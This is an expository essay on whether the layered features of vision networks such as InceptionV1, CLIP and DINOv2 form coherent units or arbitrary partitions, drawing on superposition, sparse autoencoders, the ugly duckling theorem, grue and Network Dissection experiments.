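# Do the layered features of vision networks divide images into coherent units or arbitrary partitions?

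## How a vision network builds features in layers

A vision network is a computer program that passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. The last set is the network's answer, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. The sets in between are harder to interpret. Researchers usually describe them as features, with edges and colours near the input and whole objects near the output. They disagree about whether these features divide images into coherent units or in whatever way happens to lower the network's error in training.

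InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains a neuron that responds to curved lines at one orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied it at length in *Curve Detectors*. Training scored the network only on naming the object in each photograph, not on detecting curves. Did training find a real unit of the visual world, or a convenient division that people happen to find easy to name?

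### Images, layers and neurons

A vision network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all. These values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per value. A small change to one pixel moves the point slightly. Almost all points in this space correspond to images that look like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it.

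A layer turns one such list into another. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, the output is a grid that keeps the rough layout of the image, with a fixed number of values at each position. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists the output of layer 3b, which contains the curve neuron, as a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 480 values at each. Each of the 480 values comes from a different channel, which is one detector applied at all 784 positions. Researchers usually call the whole channel a neuron. The 480 values at one position are again the coordinates of a point, this time in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron.

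What a neuron computes is simple. It multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum s through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(s) = max(s, 0). Suppose a curve neuron had only three inputs, all from simpler curve neurons in the layer below, the first with the same preferred orientation, the next slightly turned, the last facing the opposite way. Let the weights be 0.8, 0.4 and −1.2 and the bias −1. A patch with the right curve in it might produce inputs of 3, 1 and 0.5, and then

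0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.2

so the neuron fires, with strength 1.2. Turn the curve round, so that the inputs become 0.5, 1 and 3, and the sum is −3.8. The ReLU makes that zero and the neuron is silent.

The numbers in this example are invented, but their signs follow *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which found that earlier curve neurons excite a later one of similar orientation and inhibit one of opposing orientation. The real neuron has 800 weights, one for each of the 32 values at each position in a 5 by 5 window. According to Cammarata and colleagues, its sum averages about −200 before the ReLU, and it fires in 11% of cases.

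Each ReLU neuron divides the space of its inputs with a flat boundary, and its output is positive on one side and zero on the other. A layer divides its input space with hundreds of these boundaries at once, and the next layer divides that layer's output in the same way.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it, and it grows with depth. A first-layer neuron with a 3-by-3 window covers only 3 by 3 pixels, but a second-layer neuron with a 3-by-3 window onto such neurons covers 5 by 5. By layer 3b, receptive fields are large enough for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

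Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network a labelled image, measures the error in the final output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this millions of times with more images. The procedure never checks what the neurons in the middle layers respond to.

### Five networks

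Much of the evidence comes from five networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, set the standard in the same contest two years later with 22 layers and about a twelfth as many parameters. CLIP learned from pictures and captions from the internet by predicting which text belongs to which picture. DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images, with one copy of the network, the student, trained to match the output of another, the teacher. *DINOv3* (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor of the same name, whose largest version has about 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2*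 (2026), a benchmark for medical ultrasound, reports that DINOv3 was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

DINOv2 and the usual versions of CLIP and DINOv3 are vision transformers, the newer design. A transformer divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each token can draw on every other token in every layer, so its receptive field can be the whole image from the start.

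### The usual account of the layers

The standard description of what the layers contain goes back at least to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus trained a close relative of AlexNet and randomly selected channels from each layer. For each channel, they found the nine strongest responses in a set of test photographs, then ran the network's operations backwards from each response to show which pixel patterns had caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners, edges and combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

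One of their layer 5 channels shows that images that look unrelated can share a simple feature. Its nine image patches appeared to have little in common until the backward projection showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. It is just as easy to see a channel as more coherent than it is, because its nine strongest responses may look alike while the many weaker ones do not. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, guards against this by drawing example images from ten levels of activation, from faint to strongest.

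The design of a convolutional network favours a progression from simple features to objects, because an early neuron receives input from too little of the image to detect a dog. Transformers have no such limit, so they are a better test of whether the progression occurs. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2. They recorded how each neuron responded to some 113,000 images, then used an automatic method to label it with whichever of 20,000 common English words best fitted the images that activated it most. Colour words dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Words for textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and words for objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. The number of different labels roughly doubled from the early layers to the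 late ones, partly because many early neurons shared a label. In one network, 19 neurons in the first layer were labelled "green". ResNet50, a convolutional network tested for comparison, showed much the same trend.

This is decent evidence that the order holds outside the design that favours it, but weaker evidence that the words name real units. The method gives every neuron exactly one word, so it cannot show when a neuron responds to two unrelated things. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only the neurons whose word fitted better than the average for their layer, around 320 out of 768. Nor does a sequence of labels show whether the network builds objects from parts. Olah and colleagues claim that InceptionV1 does, describing a dog head assembled from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, but they acknowledge that many researchers doubt this. So far, "edges, then textures, then parts, then objects"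 is a description that mostly still needs testing.

### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The neuron, treated so far as the natural unit to examine, may be the wrong one. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle likeness, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections in a network hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 different connections.

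Meaning may lie in combinations of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and can be pictured as an arrow in activation space. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case (1, 0) or (0, 1). If features are directions, a neuron can seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things because it contributes to several directions, each with a clear meaning.

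For example, InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car neuron in one layer. Wheels excite it at the bottom of its receptive field, and car windows excite it at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

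Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover all five, using a ReLU at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not perpendicular.

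Superposition works as long as features that interfere with each other seldom occur together, as dogs and cars seldom do in the same patch of a photograph. For example, five features, A to E, can be represented by directions spaced 72 degrees apart round a circle. If only A is active, with strength 1, the reading along A's direction is 1, the readings for its neighbours B and E are 0.31 each, and those for C and D are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying the ReLU leaves only A, at 0.69. If A and C are both active at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while B gets 0.31 from both sides and has a reading of 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only B, which is absent from the image.

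The toy model used synthetic features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far the result applies to real networks. Still, the result makes a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, weaker evidence that a network's features are incoherent, because the mixture may come from reading one neuron at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, one needs a way to pull them apart without knowing beforehand what they are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a latent. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, set out the two steps in the standard form, which in slightly simpler letters is

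z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations for one image or patch. The encoder, with its table of weights E and its biases c, turns x into z, a longer list that holds the strength of each latent. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, which is one column of the table D, and adds the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activations. The constant b is a baseline, roughly the typical activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over n examples:

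L = (1/n) Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ Σₖ zᵢₖ )

The first term in the bracket is the squared distance between the activations of example i and their reconstruction. The second term penalizes every active latent by summing the strengths zᵢₖ of each latent k on example i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once and reconstruct x perfectly without explaining anything. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents and keep only the strongest.

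Gorton trained autoencoders of this kind on the early layers of InceptionV1, with up to eight times as many latents as neurons. One neuron in these layers responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents: one for each curve, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and retrained with higher values of λ. The latent for both curves then weakened, while the other two strengthened. This fits the idea that the single curves are the real features, but it also means that the list of units depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

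The autoencoder's loss does not measure meaning, so a dictionary can be sparse and accurate without being intelligible. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a related autoencoder to extract a dictionary of 32,000 directions from DINOv2, and could describe many of them in words. But Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and few active latents are at most necessary, not sufficient, for units that people can understand. Järve and colleagues speak only of "candidate" features. A latent may therefore look arbitrary because of either the network or the autoencoder.

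### Two answers, and several meanings of "coherent"

One view is that the features are coherent units because the visual world is made of recurring parts. Contours, fur, wheels and heads appear in many combinations, so detecting them helps a network classify a million photographs. Olah and colleagues came to roughly this view after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons. They attribute polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, to superposition, meaning that the network still represents each feature but packs several into the same neurons.

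The argument that the features are arbitrary partitions starts from the training procedure. Training penalizes only the final error, so any partition of the space of images (any division into regions that do not overlap and together cover it) will serve if it leads to the right labels. A so-called dog-head detector might be tracking a texture that goes with dogs in the training photographs, in which case "dog head" would be the observer's interpretation. A curve neuron is compatible with either answer, since an arbitrary partition may sometimes match a distinction that people make.

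Part of the disagreement is over the word "coherent". It can stand for quite different questions, and a network might do well on some and badly on others:

- Do some directions in activation space, such as the axes of the neurons, make better sense than directions picked at random?
- Does a feature do a consistent job, so that later layers use it for the thing it seems to detect?
- Do the images that a network puts in one category form a single region of a simple shape, or scattered fragments?
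- When something in the image changes gradually, like the angle of a curve, does the representation change gradually with it?
- Do later features consist of earlier ones, as a face consists of eyes and a nose?
- Does a feature help the network to classify new images, whether or not a person can make sense of it?
- Would another network, or another tool applied to the same network, turn up the same units?

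## What it would mean for a division to be arbitrary

Each of those questions assumes that some ways of dividing images are better than others. A sceptic can deny this, and a theorem supports the denial. If no division were better than any other, a network that groups dogs with dogs would do no better than one that groups dogs with teapots, and experiments could not show that one network's divisions were better than another's. A milder claim is that better divisions exist but training does not lead a network to them. Experiments could settle the milder claim, but only if some divisions are in fact better, so the sweeping claim needs an answer first.

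### The ugly duckling

Pictures of a tabby cat, a black cat, a fire engine and a daisy can form 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groups, including the empty one and the full one, because each picture is either in a group or out of it. Suppose every group counts as a property, however odd the group. Four groups contain both cats, because the fire engine and the daisy can each still be in or out: the cats alone, the cats with the fire engine, the cats with the daisy, and all four pictures. For the same reason, the black cat and the fire engine share four groups, as does every other pair. With n pictures there are 2ⁿ groups, and any two pictures share 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

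Counting differences does not help. Four groups contain both cats, four contain only the tabby, and four contain only the black cat. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* measures resemblance as the number of properties two things share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here that is 4 / (4 + 4 + 4), or one third, for every pair. Satosi Watanabe, who published the result in 1969, called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because a duckling and a swan are, by this measure, as alike as two swans.

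If every possible group of images counts, any two different images share the same number of groups. A picture of two by two pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 possible groups of those forms. The all-black picture shares 16,384 groups with a picture that has one white pixel, and the same number with the all-white picture.

Watanabe's version counts predicates, such as "is red" or "is round", and every combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". This avoids the objection that a mere group of things is not a property, and the arithmetic stays the same. For example, a die can land in six ways, which yields 64 predicates about the result. Each result satisfies 32 of them, and any two different results have 16 in common.

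### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a related difficulty in 1954. Given some future time t, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before t, or if it is blue and no one has. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first observed after t would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

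Whether a word seems contrived depends on the language one starts from. "Grue" seems contrived to English speakers because its definition contains a date. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a retelling of the puzzle, describes a friend whose language has no word for green but has "grue" and "bleen", which is like grue with the colours swapped. "Green" seems contrived to this friend because it means grue before t and bleen afterwards. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of a single theorem.

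Grue has a close counterpart in training. Suppose a network learns from ten of the sixteen tiny pictures, each correctly labeled yes or no. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the other six, and all 64 are compatible with a perfect training score. One of these divisions might be "mostly black", but most of the others have no name in any language. The serious form of the worry about arbitrary partitions is that training error gives no basis for choosing among them.

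### Which premise to reject

Blumson sets out the argument from the ugly duckling in steps:

1. Any two distinguishable things satisfy equally many possible predicates.
2. Every possible predicate corresponds to a property.
3. How alike two things are depends only on how many properties they share and how many they do not.
4. So any two things are equally alike.

A sceptic about vision networks must also argue that if all images are equally alike, no division can group images by similarity, and so no division is better justified than any other.

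The theorem itself is sound. Its result holds for the four pictures with only sixteen properties, so it doesn't depend on infinity, although philosophers often attribute it to the fact that any two things share infinitely many properties.

Many philosophers deny that every predicate names a property. They hold that "red" may name one while "red or not square" does not. Blumson shows that this view is harder to carry through than it looks. Striking out the predicates that nothing satisfies still leaves every pair at one third. Keeping only the most specific predicates gives each thing a single property that it shares with nothing else, so every pair falls to zero. David Armstrong, an influential defender of a short list of properties, allowed "red and square" wherever something is both, but no properties formed with "or". Yet "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or red and square", so by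 Armstrong's rules it is not a property unless it is the same one as "red and square". Applied throughout, this reasoning again leaves each thing with only one property.

There is little reason to believe the remaining premise, that only the number of properties matters. If the group consisting of the two cats has a weight of 5 and each of the other fifteen groups has a weight of 1, the cats share a weight of 8 out of 16, so their resemblance rises to one half. A cat and the fire engine share 4 out of 16, so their resemblance falls to one quarter. Blumson defends a solution of this kind and adds that a property should count for less the more varied the things that have it, so "red or orange" counts for more than "yellow or purple".

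The dispute is then over who or what sets the weights. A network's construction partly determines them. A single ReLU neuron has one flat boundary, so it can pick out only 1,882 of the 65,536 groups of tiny pictures. Every other group takes several neurons. Real networks therefore never treat all divisions alike, and the ugly duckling theorem does not apply to them as it stands. But the divisions that need few neurons are not necessarily the coherent ones.

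### Simplicity, naturalness, compression and use

The obvious way to weigh divisions is by simplicity. The obvious objection is that simplicity depends on which words are basic, and someone who treats "grue" as basic will find different divisions simple. This objection has less force against a network than against a person. InceptionV1's inputs are pixel values and its operations are fixed, so nobody has to decide which terms are basic for it. Some divisions are simpler than others by that standard, though they may still be hard to put into words, as textures often are.

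David Lewis held that the difference between green and grue lies in the world, not in language. He thought some properties are more natural than others, and would be even if nobody existed. To adapt an example from the encyclopedia, being a triangle is more natural than being a figure with three to five sides whose longest side is at most one and a half times its shortest. Lewis proposed measuring a property's naturalness by how short its definition is in terms of perfectly natural properties, which physics would supply.

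This is not much help with fur and wheels. Two wheels do not resemble each other in the charge of their particles, a point Blumson makes in more general terms. Theodore Sider has objected that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the language of physics, which would make them equally natural. Shamik Dasgupta asks why naturalness should matter at all. If we define "graturalness" as a quality that grue has more of than green, then for every reason to value naturalness there is a parallel reason to value graturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, fairly, that hardly any claim about what is valuable for its own sake could meet such a demand for justification.

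A more practical problem is that counting shared natural properties can give the wrong result when things differ by degrees. A triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 1 is almost identical to one with sides of 1, 1 and 1.01. But being equilateral is a very natural property, and only the first triangle has it. A third triangle, with sides of 1, 1 and 1.1, also lacks it. By this count, the first two triangles can therefore be less alike than the second and third, which differ more. Some philosophers look instead at the shape of a category, for instance whether it contains whatever lies between two of its members.

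Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers something closer to a measurement. His example is a frame of 900 dots that form alternating black and white blocks, with a few dots the wrong colour. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the frame can be sent as a short rule for the blocks plus a list of the nine exceptions, which takes about 90 bits at ten bits each. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. When half the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves, and the blocks are no longer there in any useful sense.

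A single frame can be given a name as short as "F", but a general scheme needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and nearly all of those names would be about as long as the frames themselves. The same limit applies to groups of images. Any one scheme has so few short descriptions that fewer than one group in a thousand can have a description that saves eleven bits or more. By this criterion, all but a small fraction of divisions are arbitrary.

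Two different divisions may both be right. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for saying that only one of them has found the real pattern. A real pattern also need not be visible. Rewriting one of the frames in base 16, as a string of digits and letters, hides the blocks but loses no information. Similarly, an experimenter who sees only a jumble in a layer's activations may be reading them in the wrong format.

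A task also gives some differences more weight than others. If the task is to name dogs, differences between dogs and cats matter, but differences between lawns do not. "Dog" and its grue-like rivals are equally useful on the training photographs, but there is no reason to expect the rivals to keep matching "dog" on new ones. Success on new images is therefore evidence that a division follows something in the world, though perhaps not what its label suggests. A division labeled "dog" may follow grass instead, if grass also appears with dogs in the new photographs.

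### Red cubes and blue eggs

Several good descriptions can fit one network. Lawrence Chan, who used to work on reverse-engineering neural networks, illustrates this with a model that classifies pictures of four objects, which are a blue egg ("blegg"), a blue cube ("blube"), a red egg ("regg") and a red cube ("rube"). There are twenty pictures to test it on. Suppose one layer represents whether the object is red and whether it is a cube, and the next layer uses these two properties to produce the object's name.

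One can describe this network with two variables, redness and cubeness, or with four features, one for each kind of object. One can also list the twenty pictures with the answer to each. All three descriptions fit the twenty answers, but in this case only the two variables match how the network computes them.

A sparse autoencoder may nevertheless learn latents for the four kinds. If redness is on one axis and cubeness on the other, a rube is the point (1, 1), a regg (1, −1), a blube (−1, 1) and a blegg (−1, −1). An autoencoder with four latents, each a direction of length 1, could use them for red, blue, cube and egg. A rube then needs two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the latents point at the four corners instead, a rube needs only one, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations, so the loss is lower for the four kinds. Since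 the network computes with two properties, the fault would lie with the autoencoder. Chan suspects that wider dictionaries go further the same way, until each picture has its own latent.

Chan places these descriptions on a spectrum. Memorisation is at one end, with one feature per example. Case analysis is in the middle, and sorts inputs into classes within which the network behaves similarly. Computational primitives, the variables that the network's own algorithm uses, are at the other end.

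As far as Chan knows, researchers have identified primitives with certainty only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, and even there with difficulty. One small network learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Chan and colleagues first tested every possible input and showed that part of the network was well described as multiplying two quantities, x and y. Chan later guessed that it used the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with straight line segments approximating the squares. Later work found that it was approximating an integral of trigonometric functions. If three accounts of such a small network could each look plausible, it is premature to speak confidently of the "true" features of InceptionV1.

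Dividing inputs into cases is useful even if the division is arbitrary. Software testers routinely sort possible inputs into classes and check a few from each. If a network treats all rubes alike but differently from reggs, someone testing whether small disturbances fool it can examine four cases instead of endless pictures. But the cases may be a poor guide to inputs outside them. Suppose training had included no red cubes. A network that represents colour and shape separately might still handle one correctly, while a network with a separate detector for each kind would have no detector for it. Altering the activations also distinguishes the two networks. In the first, a single change to redness turns bleggs into reggs and blubes into rubes, but the same result would take two different changes in a network with four independent detectors.

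### Is the whole network made of features?

Chan's example contains features by construction, but a real network might not consist entirely of features. The 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two claims that people tend to conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent some or many features as directions, and the strong claim is that they represent all or nearly all features that way. Researchers often add that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. With that addition, the strong claim implies that a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

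The essay accepts the weak claim and doubts the rest. It is unclear what counts as a single meaning, since "dog" could be one concept or a bundle of breeds. A bigger catalogue can also be worse. In the example of the eggs and cubes, three colours and three shapes need only six directions, but a large autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination. Some variables also have a function but no meaning. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and nobody could work out what the counter was for from the program's inputs.

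The most radical doubt comes from Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player may move knights correctly without consulting any inner statement of the rule, because the rule is implicit in how the whole system behaves. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search favoured it, and it need not store the reasons anywhere. If vision networks work like this, some of their behaviour has no corresponding feature to find.

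Defenders of features can drop the requirement that features mean something to humans and still keep the directions, since a network could compute entirely with directions that people find baffling. They can also point to the many directions that researchers have found and used to change behaviour predictably, which is the essay's own reason for accepting the weak claim. One reader of the essay adds that when a layer has to both combine things and decide between them, we should expect a direction, because a decision with a flat boundary depends only on the direction perpendicular to it. The AlphaZero example also applies poorly to image classifiers, which pass an image through a fixed series of layers and do not search.

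These answers defend the weak claim better than the strong one. If there were one true list of features, sufficiently wide autoencoders should converge on it. In a reply to readers, the essay's writer knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. But even if the strong claim is false, a network's divisions need not be arbitrary. Some of its computation could use well-defined features while the rest has no separable parts.

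### Tests for each kind of coherence

The replies to the sceptic let us say, for each sense of "coherent", what kind of result would count against coherence in that sense, though none of them yields a single correct division. A result that looks arbitrary counts against the network only if it persists when the experimenter changes the tool.

| Criterion | Coherent | Arbitrary | Observation that tells them apart |
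|---|---|---|---|
| Special directions | Neurons, or some other identifiable directions, respond to more unified sets of images than random directions do | Any direction looks as meaningful as any other | People judge the images that excite each direction without knowing which directions are random |
| Consistent job | Later layers use the feature for what it seems to detect | The label fits the images but not the feature's effects | Change the feature alone and compare the output with what the label predicts |
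| Shape of region | A category fills one region of simple shape | A category lies in scattered fragments | Check whether points between two members also belong |
| Continuity | Small changes in the image move the representation a little way along an orderly path | The representation jumps where the image does not | Turn a curve by small steps and record the activations |
| Hierarchy | Later features combine the parts that earlier features detect | Later features draw on an unrelated mixture | Trace the weights, then remove a part and see whether the whole goes with it |
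| Usefulness | The feature helps with new images | It helps only with the training images | Remove it and measure the error on images the network has never met |
| Reproducibility | Other networks and other tools yield the same units | The units change with the random starting weights or the tool's settings | Train again, or change the tool, and match the results |

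## Whether individual neurons pick out special directions

A layer of 256 neurons has 256 axes, one per neuron, and infinitely many other directions. The neurons' axes are special if they carry clearer content than axes chosen at random. If a random mixture of all 256 neurons picked out lamps as cleanly as any single neuron did, we would learn little from finding a "lamp neuron" about how the network divides up images.

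The axes may matter because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a layer treats its axes differently from every other direction. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The axes of a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, are not privileged, so there is little point in asking what a single entry means. The ReLU is an activation function, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports experiments with new ones that act along a different set of axes. The activations clustered only around the new axes, which suggests that the activation function causes the clustering. But a cluster need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but that they often don't.

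### Rows of similar pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference between single neurons and random mixtures of neurons. Let φ(x) be a layer's activations for image x, let eᵢ be the axis of neuron i, and let ⟨φ(x), v⟩ be the activation along a direction v. To examine neuron i, they searched images that the network had not trained on for those with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩. To examine a random direction v, they searched for those with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. They did this for a small network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet.

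Both searches produced rows of images that looked alike. The digits for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

They judged this by eye, with no score or count of how many rows looked coherent, and the captions label which of the published rows came from neurons. The descriptions are also loose. One neuron is "sensitive to upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and the "or" makes this fit a great many digits. A more basic problem is that the images producing the strongest responses can look alike even when those producing weaker responses do not, and this is as true of random directions as of neurons. If a layer places similar images near each other, the images furthest out in any direction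 will tend to be neighbours.

### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with counting. They combined several collections of labelled images into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

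The procedure for one neuron is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels at or above the threshold. Call the marked area M.
4. For each concept, compare M with L, the area that people labelled with that concept.

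The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area that M and L share divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If it exceeds this threshold for several concepts, only the one with the highest IoU counts. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

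The cut-off is low. Suppose a neuron's marked area is 5,000 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 8,000, and the two share 600. The IoU is 600 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 600), or about 0.048, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 88% of its marked pixels are not on lamps. For common concepts, though, the cut-off is strict. If black covered a fifth of all pixels, a neuron that marked 0.5% of all pixels could reach an IoU of at most about 0.005 / 0.2 = 0.025, and would fail even if every pixel it marked were black. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

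They also checked the labels with people. Raters saw fifteen images with a neuron's strongest patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) add in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that the raters did not know which labels were automatic. Their breakdown also fits the usual account, in which early layers detect simple features and later layers detect objects. Of the 57 neurons in the first layer that people could describe, 36 detected colours and two detected objects. Of the 194 in conv5, 12 detected colours and 114 detected objects.

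### Rotating a layer

*Network Dissection* tests this by comparing a layer's neurons with random axes. It gets these axes by rotation, which turns all the axes together and leaves distances and angles unchanged. For example, in a layer with only a car neuron and a dog neuron, a rotation could replace their activations c and d with 0.6c − 0.8d and 0.8c + 0.6d. A patch containing only a car would then change from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), and a patch containing only a dog from (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6). The second new axis is positive for both patches, so it looks polysemantic, although the layer has lost no information.

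Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs to name scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations and found fewer concepts the further they turned the axes. If most directions were about equally meaningful, the number of concepts should have stayed roughly the same.

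The rotation need not change the network's answers. Write f(x) for the output of conv5, g for the rest of the network and Q for the rotation. The reverse rotation is Qᵀ, so applying Q and then Qᵀ changes nothing. Now replace g with a version that begins by undoing the rotation, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr). For every image,

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The reverse rotation becomes part of the next layer's weights. Suppose a neuron in that layer has a weight of 2 for the car neuron and −1 for the dog neuron. When their activations are 3 and 1, its sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The rotation changes the activations to (1, 3) and the weights to (2, 1), but the sum is still 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

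So two networks can give identical answers to every image while one has five times as many concept detectors as the other. Accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network's neurons are meaningful, and a network with less meaningful neurons may work just as well. Both networks also have the same training error, so minimizing that error does not in itself favor meaningful axes.

The neurons most likely do better than random axes because of the ReLU. The experiment rotates the activations after the ReLU. If the ReLU acted on the rotated values instead, the dog patch (−0.8, 0.6) would become (0, 0.6), and rotating back would give (0.48, 0.36), which is more car than dog. Training has to find features that are preserved when a ReLU is applied to each neuron, and a feature that has a neuron to itself is easily preserved. The rotation experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not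 test it.

The 80% drop refutes the claim that neurons are no better than random mixtures, at least for this layer and this way of counting. It is consistent with the milder idea that the space as a whole holds the meaning, because the rotated layer still contains the car direction, at (0.6, 0.8), and has lost only the match between features and axes. The count may also exaggerate the difference, because twenty rotated axes that all matched "sky" would add only one concept to the total.

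### Missing labels and misleading pictures

Network Dissection can recognize only concepts labelled in Broden, so a neuron that responds reliably to something else scores badly, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between automatic and human labels is widest in the first layer, where raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels but 82% of those written by people. Missing labels do not easily explain the effect of the rotation, since Broden was the same before and after it. A determined sceptic could still argue that the rotated axes detect things for which English has no word.

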